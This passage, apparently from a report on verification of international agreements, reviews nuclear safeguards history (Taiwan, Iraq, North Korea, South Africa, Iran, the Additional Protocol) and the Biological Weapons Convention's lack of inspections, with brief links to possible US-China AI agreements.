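Taiwan's leaders had similar fears. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and in an estimate that November, American intelligence analysts judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The reactor was the same model as India's and ran from 1973 to 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations, but the agency continued inspections under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

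*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) documents how Taiwan repeatedly promised to give up nuclear reprocessing and was then found pursuing it again. In October 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. They sent a team of experts, and Taiwan's foreign minister told the team that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. By the summer of 1976 American embassies were again reporting negotiations for a plant, and Rudolf Rometsch, the IAEA's head of safeguards, had found signs of possible secret reprocessing work at Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. In September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo's government promised to do nothing further related to reprocessing. Four months later, American officials discovered that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology.

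Inspectors contributed more in Taiwan than in South Korea. Early in 1977 a source who was probably an IAEA inspector told an American official that safeguards did not cover an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond. Someone could have removed used fuel through it. Inspectors had not found any diversion, and blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation more than the safeguards themselves. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* credits the IAEA with a vital role in uncovering Taiwan's secret work in the 1970s. The agency also installed more cameras and examined irradiated fuel from the reactor.

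But the IAEA could not force Taiwan to close any of its facilities. In March 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over all its plutonium, give up enrichment and heavy-water production, and avoid any activity that Washington considered useful for a nuclear explosive. These terms went far beyond what the NPT required, but Chiang accepted them in April. American teams then visited regularly to check compliance, in effect a second inspection system run by the country that Taiwan depended on for its defence.

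In the summer of 1978 an American team found signs of a possible secret enrichment programme at a Taiwanese military research institute, and Washington protested again. Chiang complained that the United States was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and repeated his assurance that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons.

By the mid-1980s, the programme aimed to be within three to six months of being able to build a weapon, according to the publisher's description of Albright and Stricker's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. This time an informer exposed it. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, had been passing information to the CIA, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. He left for the United States in January 1988. American officials soon visited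 the institute and found a hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material), which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium in it. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor, and a new president, Lee Teng-hui, signed another promise.

Taiwan gave assurances in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, on top of its treaty obligation, but kept returning to nuclear work that troubled Washington. Each promise gave the Americans something specific to complain about the next time. The complaints were effective because the Americans had good information and Taiwan depended on them for reactor fuel and protection.

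### Sweden and Switzerland

Other countries gave up pursuing nuclear weapons without an ally threatening to abandon the alliance. Sweden's defence researchers began studying the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s its military commander argued publicly for acquiring one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the idea. The government kept postponing a decision while it paid for research it described as protection against nuclear attack. Military officers also came to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. The United States discouraged the project too, so the decision was not purely domestic. But Sweden had largely decided against a bomb by the time it signed the NPT in 1968, so the treaty came too late to have caused that decision.

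Switzerland took longer to give up the nuclear option. Its government declared in 1958 that the army should have nuclear weapons if necessary. In 1962 voters rejected a proposal to forbid them, and in 1963 they rejected one to require a referendum on them. Then a new fighter aircraft, the Mirage, went far over budget, and the scandal damaged the military's plans for expensive weapons. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but ratified it only in 1977, and a small official committee kept studying nuclear weapons until 1988.

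### Why signatories make a poor comparison

Countries like Sweden make it hard to measure what the NPT achieved. The states with the least interest in nuclear weapons were the readiest to join, so comparing how often members and non-members tried to build weapons would not isolate the treaty's effect.

Comparing treaty members with non-members can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten states out of a hundred seriously want a bomb, and that half of those ten will start a programme whether or not they join the treaty. Of the 90 uninterested states, 86 join, but only four of the ten interested states do. Two of the treaty's 90 members then start programmes, or about 2 per cent, compared with three of the ten non-members, or 30 per cent. The treaty appears to cut the risk by more than nine-tenths, although it has had no effect.

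Researchers try to correct for this by comparing states with similar security threats, rivalries and industrial abilities. A government's desire for a bomb is harder to measure, especially if the government hides it. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for some states being more inclined to join treaties, and still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result suggests that the treaty did more than attract states that never wanted the bomb, but it depends on how well the correction captures what governments secretly wanted.

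*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 13 quantitative studies with varying results and examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. Doubt is reasonable because few states have ever tried to build a bomb and almost every state has joined the treaty, which leaves a very small and unusual group for comparison. The treaty may also affect countries outside it, for example by encouraging suppliers to refuse them equipment, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss that effect.

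A companion piece, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, gives evidence more favourable to the treaty. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The treaty's defenders argue that it reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing and so makes cheating less attractive. This argument fits the South Korean case fairly well. But the same record includes Taiwan in 1988 as a success, even though a spy and American threats seem to have mattered more there than the IAEA.

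Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that a selection effect makes American sanctions look less effective than they are, because the states most vulnerable to them do not start weapons programmes. It draws on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, the governments that have gone ahead have mostly been those with little to lose. Sanctions rarely stopped these governments, but the threat had already deterred others. If Miller is right, much of the restraint attributed to the NPT may have come from dependence on the United States. The two influences are hard to separate, because the treaty helped define the conduct that Washington would punish.

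### Pressure on allies and pressure on rivals

Treaty commitments were useful to the governments applying the pressure, because without them American demands would have looked more like the private preferences of a powerful ally. Canada could make ratification a condition of supplying a reactor. One State Department cable described the basic issue with South Korea as whether it would give adequate assurance that it intended "to observe the NPT", and Washington later asked Taiwan to confirm that it considered itself bound by the treaty.

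It is unclear from South Korea and Taiwan how much signing the treaty mattered by itself, because both countries had signed and both relied on American protection. India and Pakistan had not signed, and Burr notes that the United States could not change the direction of their nuclear activities. Iraq and North Korea are a harder test of the treaty, since they joined it but did not depend on the United States.

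Great powers do not have this kind of leverage over each other. The United States could threaten South Korea's reactor loan and defence, and it could send inspectors to Taiwan almost every year. It also learned a great deal from friendly diplomats, indiscreet officials and a senior engineer working with the CIA. It had no comparable influence over the Soviet Union and has none over China today. A great power that catches its rival cheating can protest, restrict trade or abandon its own restraint, but each of these also harms the country that does it, and the last ends the agreement.

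Rivals may find it easier to restrain other countries together than to restrain each other. Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), use a game-theoretic model to argue that the NPT system worked this way, with each superpower stopping its own allies and clients from getting the bomb as long as the other did the same. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could use similar influence over countries that need their chips, money or protection. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases offer no substitute for verifying limits on American and Chinese laboratories, because the pressure that worked in those cases came from a protector, which neither the United States nor China has.

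## Iraq, North Korea and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq signed the NPT in 1968 and accepted IAEA inspections in 1972. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the uranium that Iraq had declared. In the 1980s other buildings at the same centre housed part of a secret weapons programme.

Iraq enriched uranium mainly by a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms curve a little more tightly, so a collector can catch them separately. The method uses a lot of electricity, but Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, and few people outside Iraq were looking for such an old technique.

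Inspectors uncovered this work only after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its whole nuclear programme to inspection. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of the enrichment equipment. Baker writes that Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons. It was probably still a few years away, because its plants had produced far less enriched uranium than a bomb needs, but IAEA inspections had not slowed it.

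### Why inspectors missed it

Much of the secret work took place where inspectors had no right to go on routine visits. At Tuwaitha, an inspector could check the fuel in a declared reactor but could not ask to see the building next door.

The IAEA also had powers it was not using. It could request a special inspection at an undeclared site, sample dust for traces of secret work, and ask for the design of a new plant much earlier than it did. It had let states wait to submit designs until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could spend years building an enrichment plant without telling anyone. Baker notes that the agency decided only after 1991 that its existing agreements allowed it to take samples and request designs earlier.

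The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has rarely used special inspections. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) attributes this to political sensitivity and unclear procedures. The agency also needed grounds for suspicion, and its inspectors seldom had any because they saw only declared material.

Even with full access, the agency had no instrument that could search a country for a plant at an unknown location. A neutron counter works only next to the container it measures. Satellites could cover more ground, but the best ones belonged to governments, and even American intelligence had missed much of the Iraqi programme.

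Baker collects several explanations for why the 1971 rules left this gap. Experts say negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own. They also say wider access for inspectors was politically unacceptable, and that the IAEA had no good way to detect undeclared plants. Baker warns that these experts cite little or no evidence. The explanation about access fits the record best, since West Germany and Japan had worked hard to restrict inspectors to a few fixed points. Philip Farley of the State Department had pointed out the gap in 1967, so it was not an oversight.

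### South Africa and the problem of a complete list

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 with a stock of highly enriched uranium and an enrichment plant that had run for years. Inspectors could measure the uranium it declared, but they also had to judge whether it had declared everything, because a government that omitted enough uranium for one bomb from its first declaration could keep it out of the accounts permanently.

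Inspectors worked backwards through the daily operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant, calculated how much enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared the result with the stock. The figures did not match at first, and explaining the difference took further work. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Inspectors then also visited the former weapons sites.

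According to Baker, the IAEA learned from this case what it would need to verify that a country has no undeclared facilities. But this government was unusually helpful. It had given up its bombs and wanted others to believe it, so it handed over its operating records. A state that was still hiding something would have been very unlikely to do that.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union, under American pressure, had made membership a condition for supplying four power reactors. It missed the eighteen-month deadline for a safeguards agreement and did not sign one until 1992. Peh and Park describe how it used the delay to bargain, for example by demanding inspections of American bases in South Korea in return. American intelligence had already noticed suspicious buildings at North Korea's nuclear centre in Yongbyon.

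In its first declaration, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993. They sampled nuclear waste and the residue in glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

The residue contained a clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 and loses half its atoms in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again each time someone separates a batch. After t years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

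Americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If a plant has separated plutonium only once, its residues should all give the same date. The share of another form, plutonium-240, grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, so it shows whether the batches came from the same kind of fuel.

The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991, from fuel that had spent different lengths of time in the reactor. According to Peh and Park, IAEA officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms, enough for one bomb or possibly two.

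The estimate was so wide because inspectors can use isotope ratios to work out the age of a batch but not its size. A speck of residue looks the same whether it comes from a gram or ten kilograms. The liquid and solid waste from reprocessing would have helped to determine the amount. In the autumn of 1992, American satellite images showed camouflaged waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to visit two sites, and then refused its request for a special inspection.

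In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April and referred the case to the Security Council, whose members could not agree on a response because China might have vetoed it. The Council called on North Korea to comply, and the United States opened talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for several years, but North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

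Peh and Park argue that the treaty worked in this case up to 2003, because it was meant to expose violations and other institutions were meant to enforce it. They point out that the Security Council based its resolution on the IAEA's finding, not on American intelligence. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, who did better than in Iraq. But the timing counts against the treaty. North Korea carried out all three reprocessing operations after its deadline for a safeguards agreement and before its first inspection, so the inspectors discovered plutonium that it had already separated.

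### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA began work on a new inspection system, calling the project Programme 93+2 because it hoped to have the system ready within two years. According to NTI (2021), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the aim was to detect undeclared material as well as prevent the diversion of declared material. The agency could introduce some measures immediately under its existing agreements, including environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited. Others needed new legal authority, so governments negotiated the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

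Environmental sampling works because nuclear plants leave traces even when their operators are careful. An inspector wipes a wall or a piece of equipment with a clean cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. Laboratory staff can pick out single particles, some about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure their isotopes. A particle with 60 per cent uranium-235 proves that someone enriched uranium to that level.

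A particle of enriched uranium does not prove where the enrichment took place. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan, and later analysis largely supported this explanation. Sampling can still reveal what happened at a site after its owner has tried to remove the evidence. In 2008, inspectors found particles of processed uranium at Dair Alzour in Syria, where Israel had bombed a building the year before. The IAEA eventually concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, but the finding came too late to serve as a warning.

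### What the Additional Protocol requires

Under the protocol a state must report much more than its nuclear material. The additional information covers:

- every building on the site of a nuclear facility, including those with no nuclear material;
- uranium mines and mills, and more of the places that hold nuclear waste;
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make equipment such as centrifuges;
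- nuclear facilities that have closed.

These declarations make it harder for a state to explain away a secret workshop. Before the protocol, a government could truthfully say it had no duty to report a centrifuge factory. If a government now leaves such a factory out of its declaration and inspectors learn of it, the omission is itself a reason for suspicion.

Inspectors can visit the places on this list at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes less for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The protocol calls these visits complementary access. Inspectors can also ask to go to any other location in the country, but they must start by taking environmental samples there. If the samples do not resolve the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way, for example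 at a neighbouring location. A state can also cover or remove sensitive items that have nothing to do with the inspection.

Governments cut these powers back during the negotiations. Early drafts would have let inspectors take samples almost anywhere, for any purpose, and several states doubted that their constitutions permitted this. Others said they could not get inspectors into a building at two hours' notice when their own nuclear officials had no right to enter it. Developing countries feared that the new measures would take money from technical aid. As in 1967, the nuclear powers offered to accept some inspection of their own civilian plants, which helped calm worries about unfair competition.

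The agency still has to know where to look. Commercial satellites now provide images that only a few governments could once obtain, and the agency bought more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In the same year it collected nearly 1,000 samples and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. But satellite images seldom show what is inside a building. Baker concludes that the IAEA finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and has no independent method for finding secret plants that is nearly as thorough as its checks on declared ones.

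Spy agencies and inspectors need each other. A spy agency may know about a site but be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source, and other governments may not believe its claims anyway. An inspector's sample is much harder to dismiss. Before the protocol, though, the IAEA had little power to follow up a tip, as it found when North Korea refused to let inspectors into the waste sites.

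### A repair that states could refuse

Twenty-three years passed between the signing of the NPT and the discovery of Iraq's programme, and almost six more before the IAEA had a model agreement aimed at undeclared sites. Baker quotes Rafael Grossi, now the agency's director general, as saying that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". North Korea and South Africa also influenced the reform, but the embarrassment over Iraq made governments act on a weakness they had known about for a generation.

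By then most states had signed agreements based on the 1971 text, and the IAEA could not change these without each state's consent. The protocol therefore became a separate agreement that a state may decline, and Baker notes that governments do not generally regard it as an obligation under the NPT.

Baker blames the original negotiators for building in too little flexibility. A clause in 1971 obliging states to accept every future improvement might have avoided the problem, but West Germany and Japan would probably have stayed out. Some negotiators also feared that flexible rules could become weaker over time. Taking samples at declared sites needed no new signatures, and the IAEA could start within a few years. The measures that required ratification took much longer and still do not apply everywhere.

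The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a list of signatures and ratifications, shows how widely the time between signing a protocol and bringing it into force varied. Australia signed in September 1997 and had its protocol in force by December. Austria signed in 1998, but its protocol did not enter into force until April 2004. Algeria signed in 2018, and its protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024.

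At the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with an additional protocol in force, 138 of them with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force at the end of 2024. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had neither. Most of the 47 have little nuclear industry, but Brazil, Egypt and Syria were among them.

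After a country accepts the protocol, the IAEA must still study it for secret sites, sometimes for years, before it will state that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. For 2024 the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements. For 61 others it could vouch only for the declared material. Baker reports that evaluations were unfinished for 60 of 132 states in 2021.

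### How much the clean record proves

Baker compares the best verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty with earlier systems. The best system for nonproliferation is a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol. For arms limits between Washington and Moscow, it is the inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties on long-range weapons, and for test bans, it is the international network of sensors. None of these has had a known major failure, but the weaker systems have. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under comprehensive agreements without the protocol, and inspectors also missed South Korean and Yugoslav efforts.

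This is reasonable evidence that stronger systems work better. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would catch a determined cheat, because few have tried. The sensor network has the best record, having detected all six North Korean tests. But even a network that missed two in five tests would have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting six in a row, so confidence in the sensors rests more on physics than on this count.

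The protocol has been tested even less. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying it, and of only one, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme under it. Samples from three suspect sites in Iran contained man-made uranium particles. The agency has since linked such sites to work that Iran carried out up to the early 2000s, so inspectors were finding traces of old work, not stopping a current project. States can also choose whether to accept the protocol, and a government that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse. The absence of known secret plants may therefore reflect which states joined as much as what inspectors could find.

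Baker says that under the earlier system, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility covered by a comprehensive agreement. Iraq came close to doing so. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel for a single bomb. The bombing of January 1991 interrupted the work before Iraq had extracted any. Regular inspections might have exposed the loss, but Iraq seems to have been willing to take that risk.

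Baker thinks there are probably few failures that nobody knows about, because a state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige wants others to know, and new governments often reveal what their predecessors did. This argument is persuasive for finished arsenals, although Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce theirs. It is weaker for a programme that stopped halfway, which would leave much less for a later government to reveal.

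Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow with the strongest verification systems, the only accusation of serious secret cheating came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied mostly on satellites and other intelligence for detection. The two governments never resolved the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The last of the START treaties expired in February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues note that nothing has replaced it. Good verification helped these agreements work, but it could not preserve them once the parties no longer wanted them.

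### Locked out of Iran and North Korea

Inspectors have not worked in North Korea since 2009, so the IAEA monitors its nuclear sites from outside the country. In November 2026 Grossi told the agency's Board that North Korea was enlarging its uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon and had finished the exterior of the extension by the end of October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. The agency can detect such construction but cannot stop it.

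Iran remains in the treaty, but inspectors can no longer monitor most of its nuclear material. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the first UN sanctions took four more years. Inspectors later had detailed access to Iran's declared plants. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger.

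Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November Iran declared the agreement void, according to the agency report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors who visited Iran in September 2026 saw only the Bushehr power plant (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

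Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Baker puts the normal interval between inspections of the most sensitive material at one month. By December 2026 the agency had not checked the stock for about 18 months, and could not say how much was left or where it was. The agency therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, but that is not evidence that Iran has done so.

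One plant fits neither the declared nor the undeclared category. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution, and China and Russia would probably veto any new sanctions, according to Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and Iran's conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني»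 في غياب المفتشين* (2026)). The Additional Protocol would not solve the problem of access, because Iran is already refusing access that its older agreement requires.

The dispute also dominated the NPT Review Conference in New York in April and May 2026. The parties hold these conferences about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that this was the third in a row to fail. Negotiators had already removed from the draft a reference to Iran's non-compliance and any expression of concern about North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference president did not say who had blocked agreement, but Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes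 the deadlock to Iran.

The treaty and its safeguards agreements remain in force even when a review conference produces no final document. But these conferences are among the few places where all the parties could agree to treat the Additional Protocol as an NPT requirement. Until they do, each government can decide whether inspectors may look for sites it has not declared.

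## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban that never gained inspections

Nuclear inspectors gained wider powers after 1991, at least in the states that accepted them. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and it had 187 parties by 2024. It opened for signature in 1972, four years after the NPT, and still has no inspectors, which suggests that signing a ban is not enough to produce inspections.

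### Why governments signed without inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons in war, but not their possession. In the late 1960s, diplomats in Geneva discussed banning the possession of both chemical and biological weapons. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, partly because Western armies saw little use for them. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight can spoil an attack, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side.

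On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His administration thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly help poorer countries. Because the United States had already given up these weapons, it risked very little by joining a treaty without inspections. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be no worse off than it would have been without the treaty.

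The Soviet Union had wanted a single ban that also covered chemical weapons, but it gave way in March 1971. That August, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts, which left out a British proposal for the UN to investigate alleged attacks.

Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because whether the convention bans an agent depends on what it is for. A party may keep anthrax or plague to develop vaccines or protect its troops, in whatever amounts peaceful purposes justify, and the convention sets no numerical limits. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, an example that Daley, in War on the Rocks, borrows from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe.

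Microbes also multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour can in principle become about a million bacteria in ten hours, after 20 doublings. Real production is slower, but a state that can hide a vial and later use an ordinary-looking factory does not need to hide a large stockpile. So biology has no good equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity".

### Complaints and declarations

A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself.

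Governments have hardly used either procedure. In 1997 Cuba requested consultations after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island, and the meeting reached no clear conclusion. The first formal complaint to the Council came in October 2022, fifty years after the convention opened for signature, when Russia asked for an investigation of American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia.

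Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. In most years fewer than half submitted one, though the share has risen recently. Nobody checks the contents. The Soviet Union submitted declarations in the late 1980s while concealing the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when it got a support unit with three full-time employees.

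### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments responsible for its official paperwork. In 1973, a year after signing, it began to build Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and produced enormous quantities of anthrax, smallpox and other agents, some of them prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile. (Some estimates of this size include military laboratories outside Biopreparat.)

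The programme nearly came to light in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city and asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. Moscow gave the same explanation, and the United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

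Outside experts disagreed for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city to interview victims' families and map where people had been on the day of the suspected release. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line farther out. His team estimated that a few milligrams to nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

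Only defectors exposed the programme as a whole. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager, went to the United States in 1992. After Pasechnik's account, Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet Union to let experts visit. In January 1991 British and American teams toured four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, including chambers for testing explosive devices, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached Russia's military laboratories.

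*Verification methods for international AI agreements* attributes the convention's failure to detect the programme to its lack of verification. That lack surely contributed, but the paper may overstate what inspections on the nuclear model would have found. Nuclear inspectors of the time missed Iraq's secret programme at a research centre they were visiting. Routine visits to declared vaccine plants might have made Biopreparat's work more awkward, but probably wouldn't have got inspectors into a military laboratory. The visitors in 1991 recognised what they saw partly because Pasechnik had told his debriefers what to look for.

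### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group studied 21 measures, including satellite images, declarations, sampling and continuous monitoring by inspectors. In 1993 it reported that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help.

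At a conference the next year, most governments wanted to continue. A committee paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) describes a general view that the report was a good basis for strengthening the convention. It also notes open questions about which agents and quantities to cover. The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

Progress was slow. A draft published by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) has square brackets around wording that governments had not agreed on, including the duty to submit a first declaration, the 60-day deadline for it, the organisation that would receive it, and the word "verification".

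By 2001 negotiators had two texts, a long draft with disputed passages still in brackets and a compromise written by the chairman. Under the compromise, states would have declared their most relevant sites and received a limited number of visits, and a new organisation could have investigated suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the whole approach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reports that the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a country could still hide major violations at sites it did not have to declare. The United States also feared that visits would expose drug companies' secrets and its own defensive research. That September *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, work that the government considered defensive but would have found hard to explain to inspectors.

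Other governments had their own objections. China, Iran, Pakistan and several other developing countries wanted Western states to drop export controls on biological equipment sold to parties to the convention, but the Western states refused. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold amounts, which others thought could weaken a ban based on purpose. The European Union was willing to accept the chairman's text because declarations and visits would make cheating harder, though not impossible.

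Mahley was right about undeclared facilities, but Philip Farley of the State Department had said much the same about the NPT's safeguards in 1967. Those safeguards still gave the IAEA a base to build on after Iraq. In 2001 Washington applied a stricter standard, and its wish to protect companies and defence laboratories probably made a weak system seem less worthwhile.

### The working group of 2022

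Verification remained off the agenda for two decades. In 2021, according to CBW Events, a reporting service run by the researcher Richard Guthrie, an American official proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance". The review conference of December 2022 set one up. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reports that a draft circulated a day before the conference ended would have created two further bodies immediately, instead of asking the working group to recommend them.

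The BWC Working Group may consider seven subjects, including compliance and verification. Its mandate extends to "possible legally-binding measures", according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). But it decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025)). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* observes that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification mechanisms. The announcement has not yet made the talks much easier. The working group failed to finish its report that December (CBW Events, *Closure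 of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). At the annual meeting the following week, the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting, scheduled for three days, closed on its first (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025)).

The next summer's session went better, despite a bad first day. Delegates reopened wording they had accepted informally, and the American delegation raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). By the end of the week governments had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). That figure is a weak guide to the chance of success, because any government can still block the whole report.

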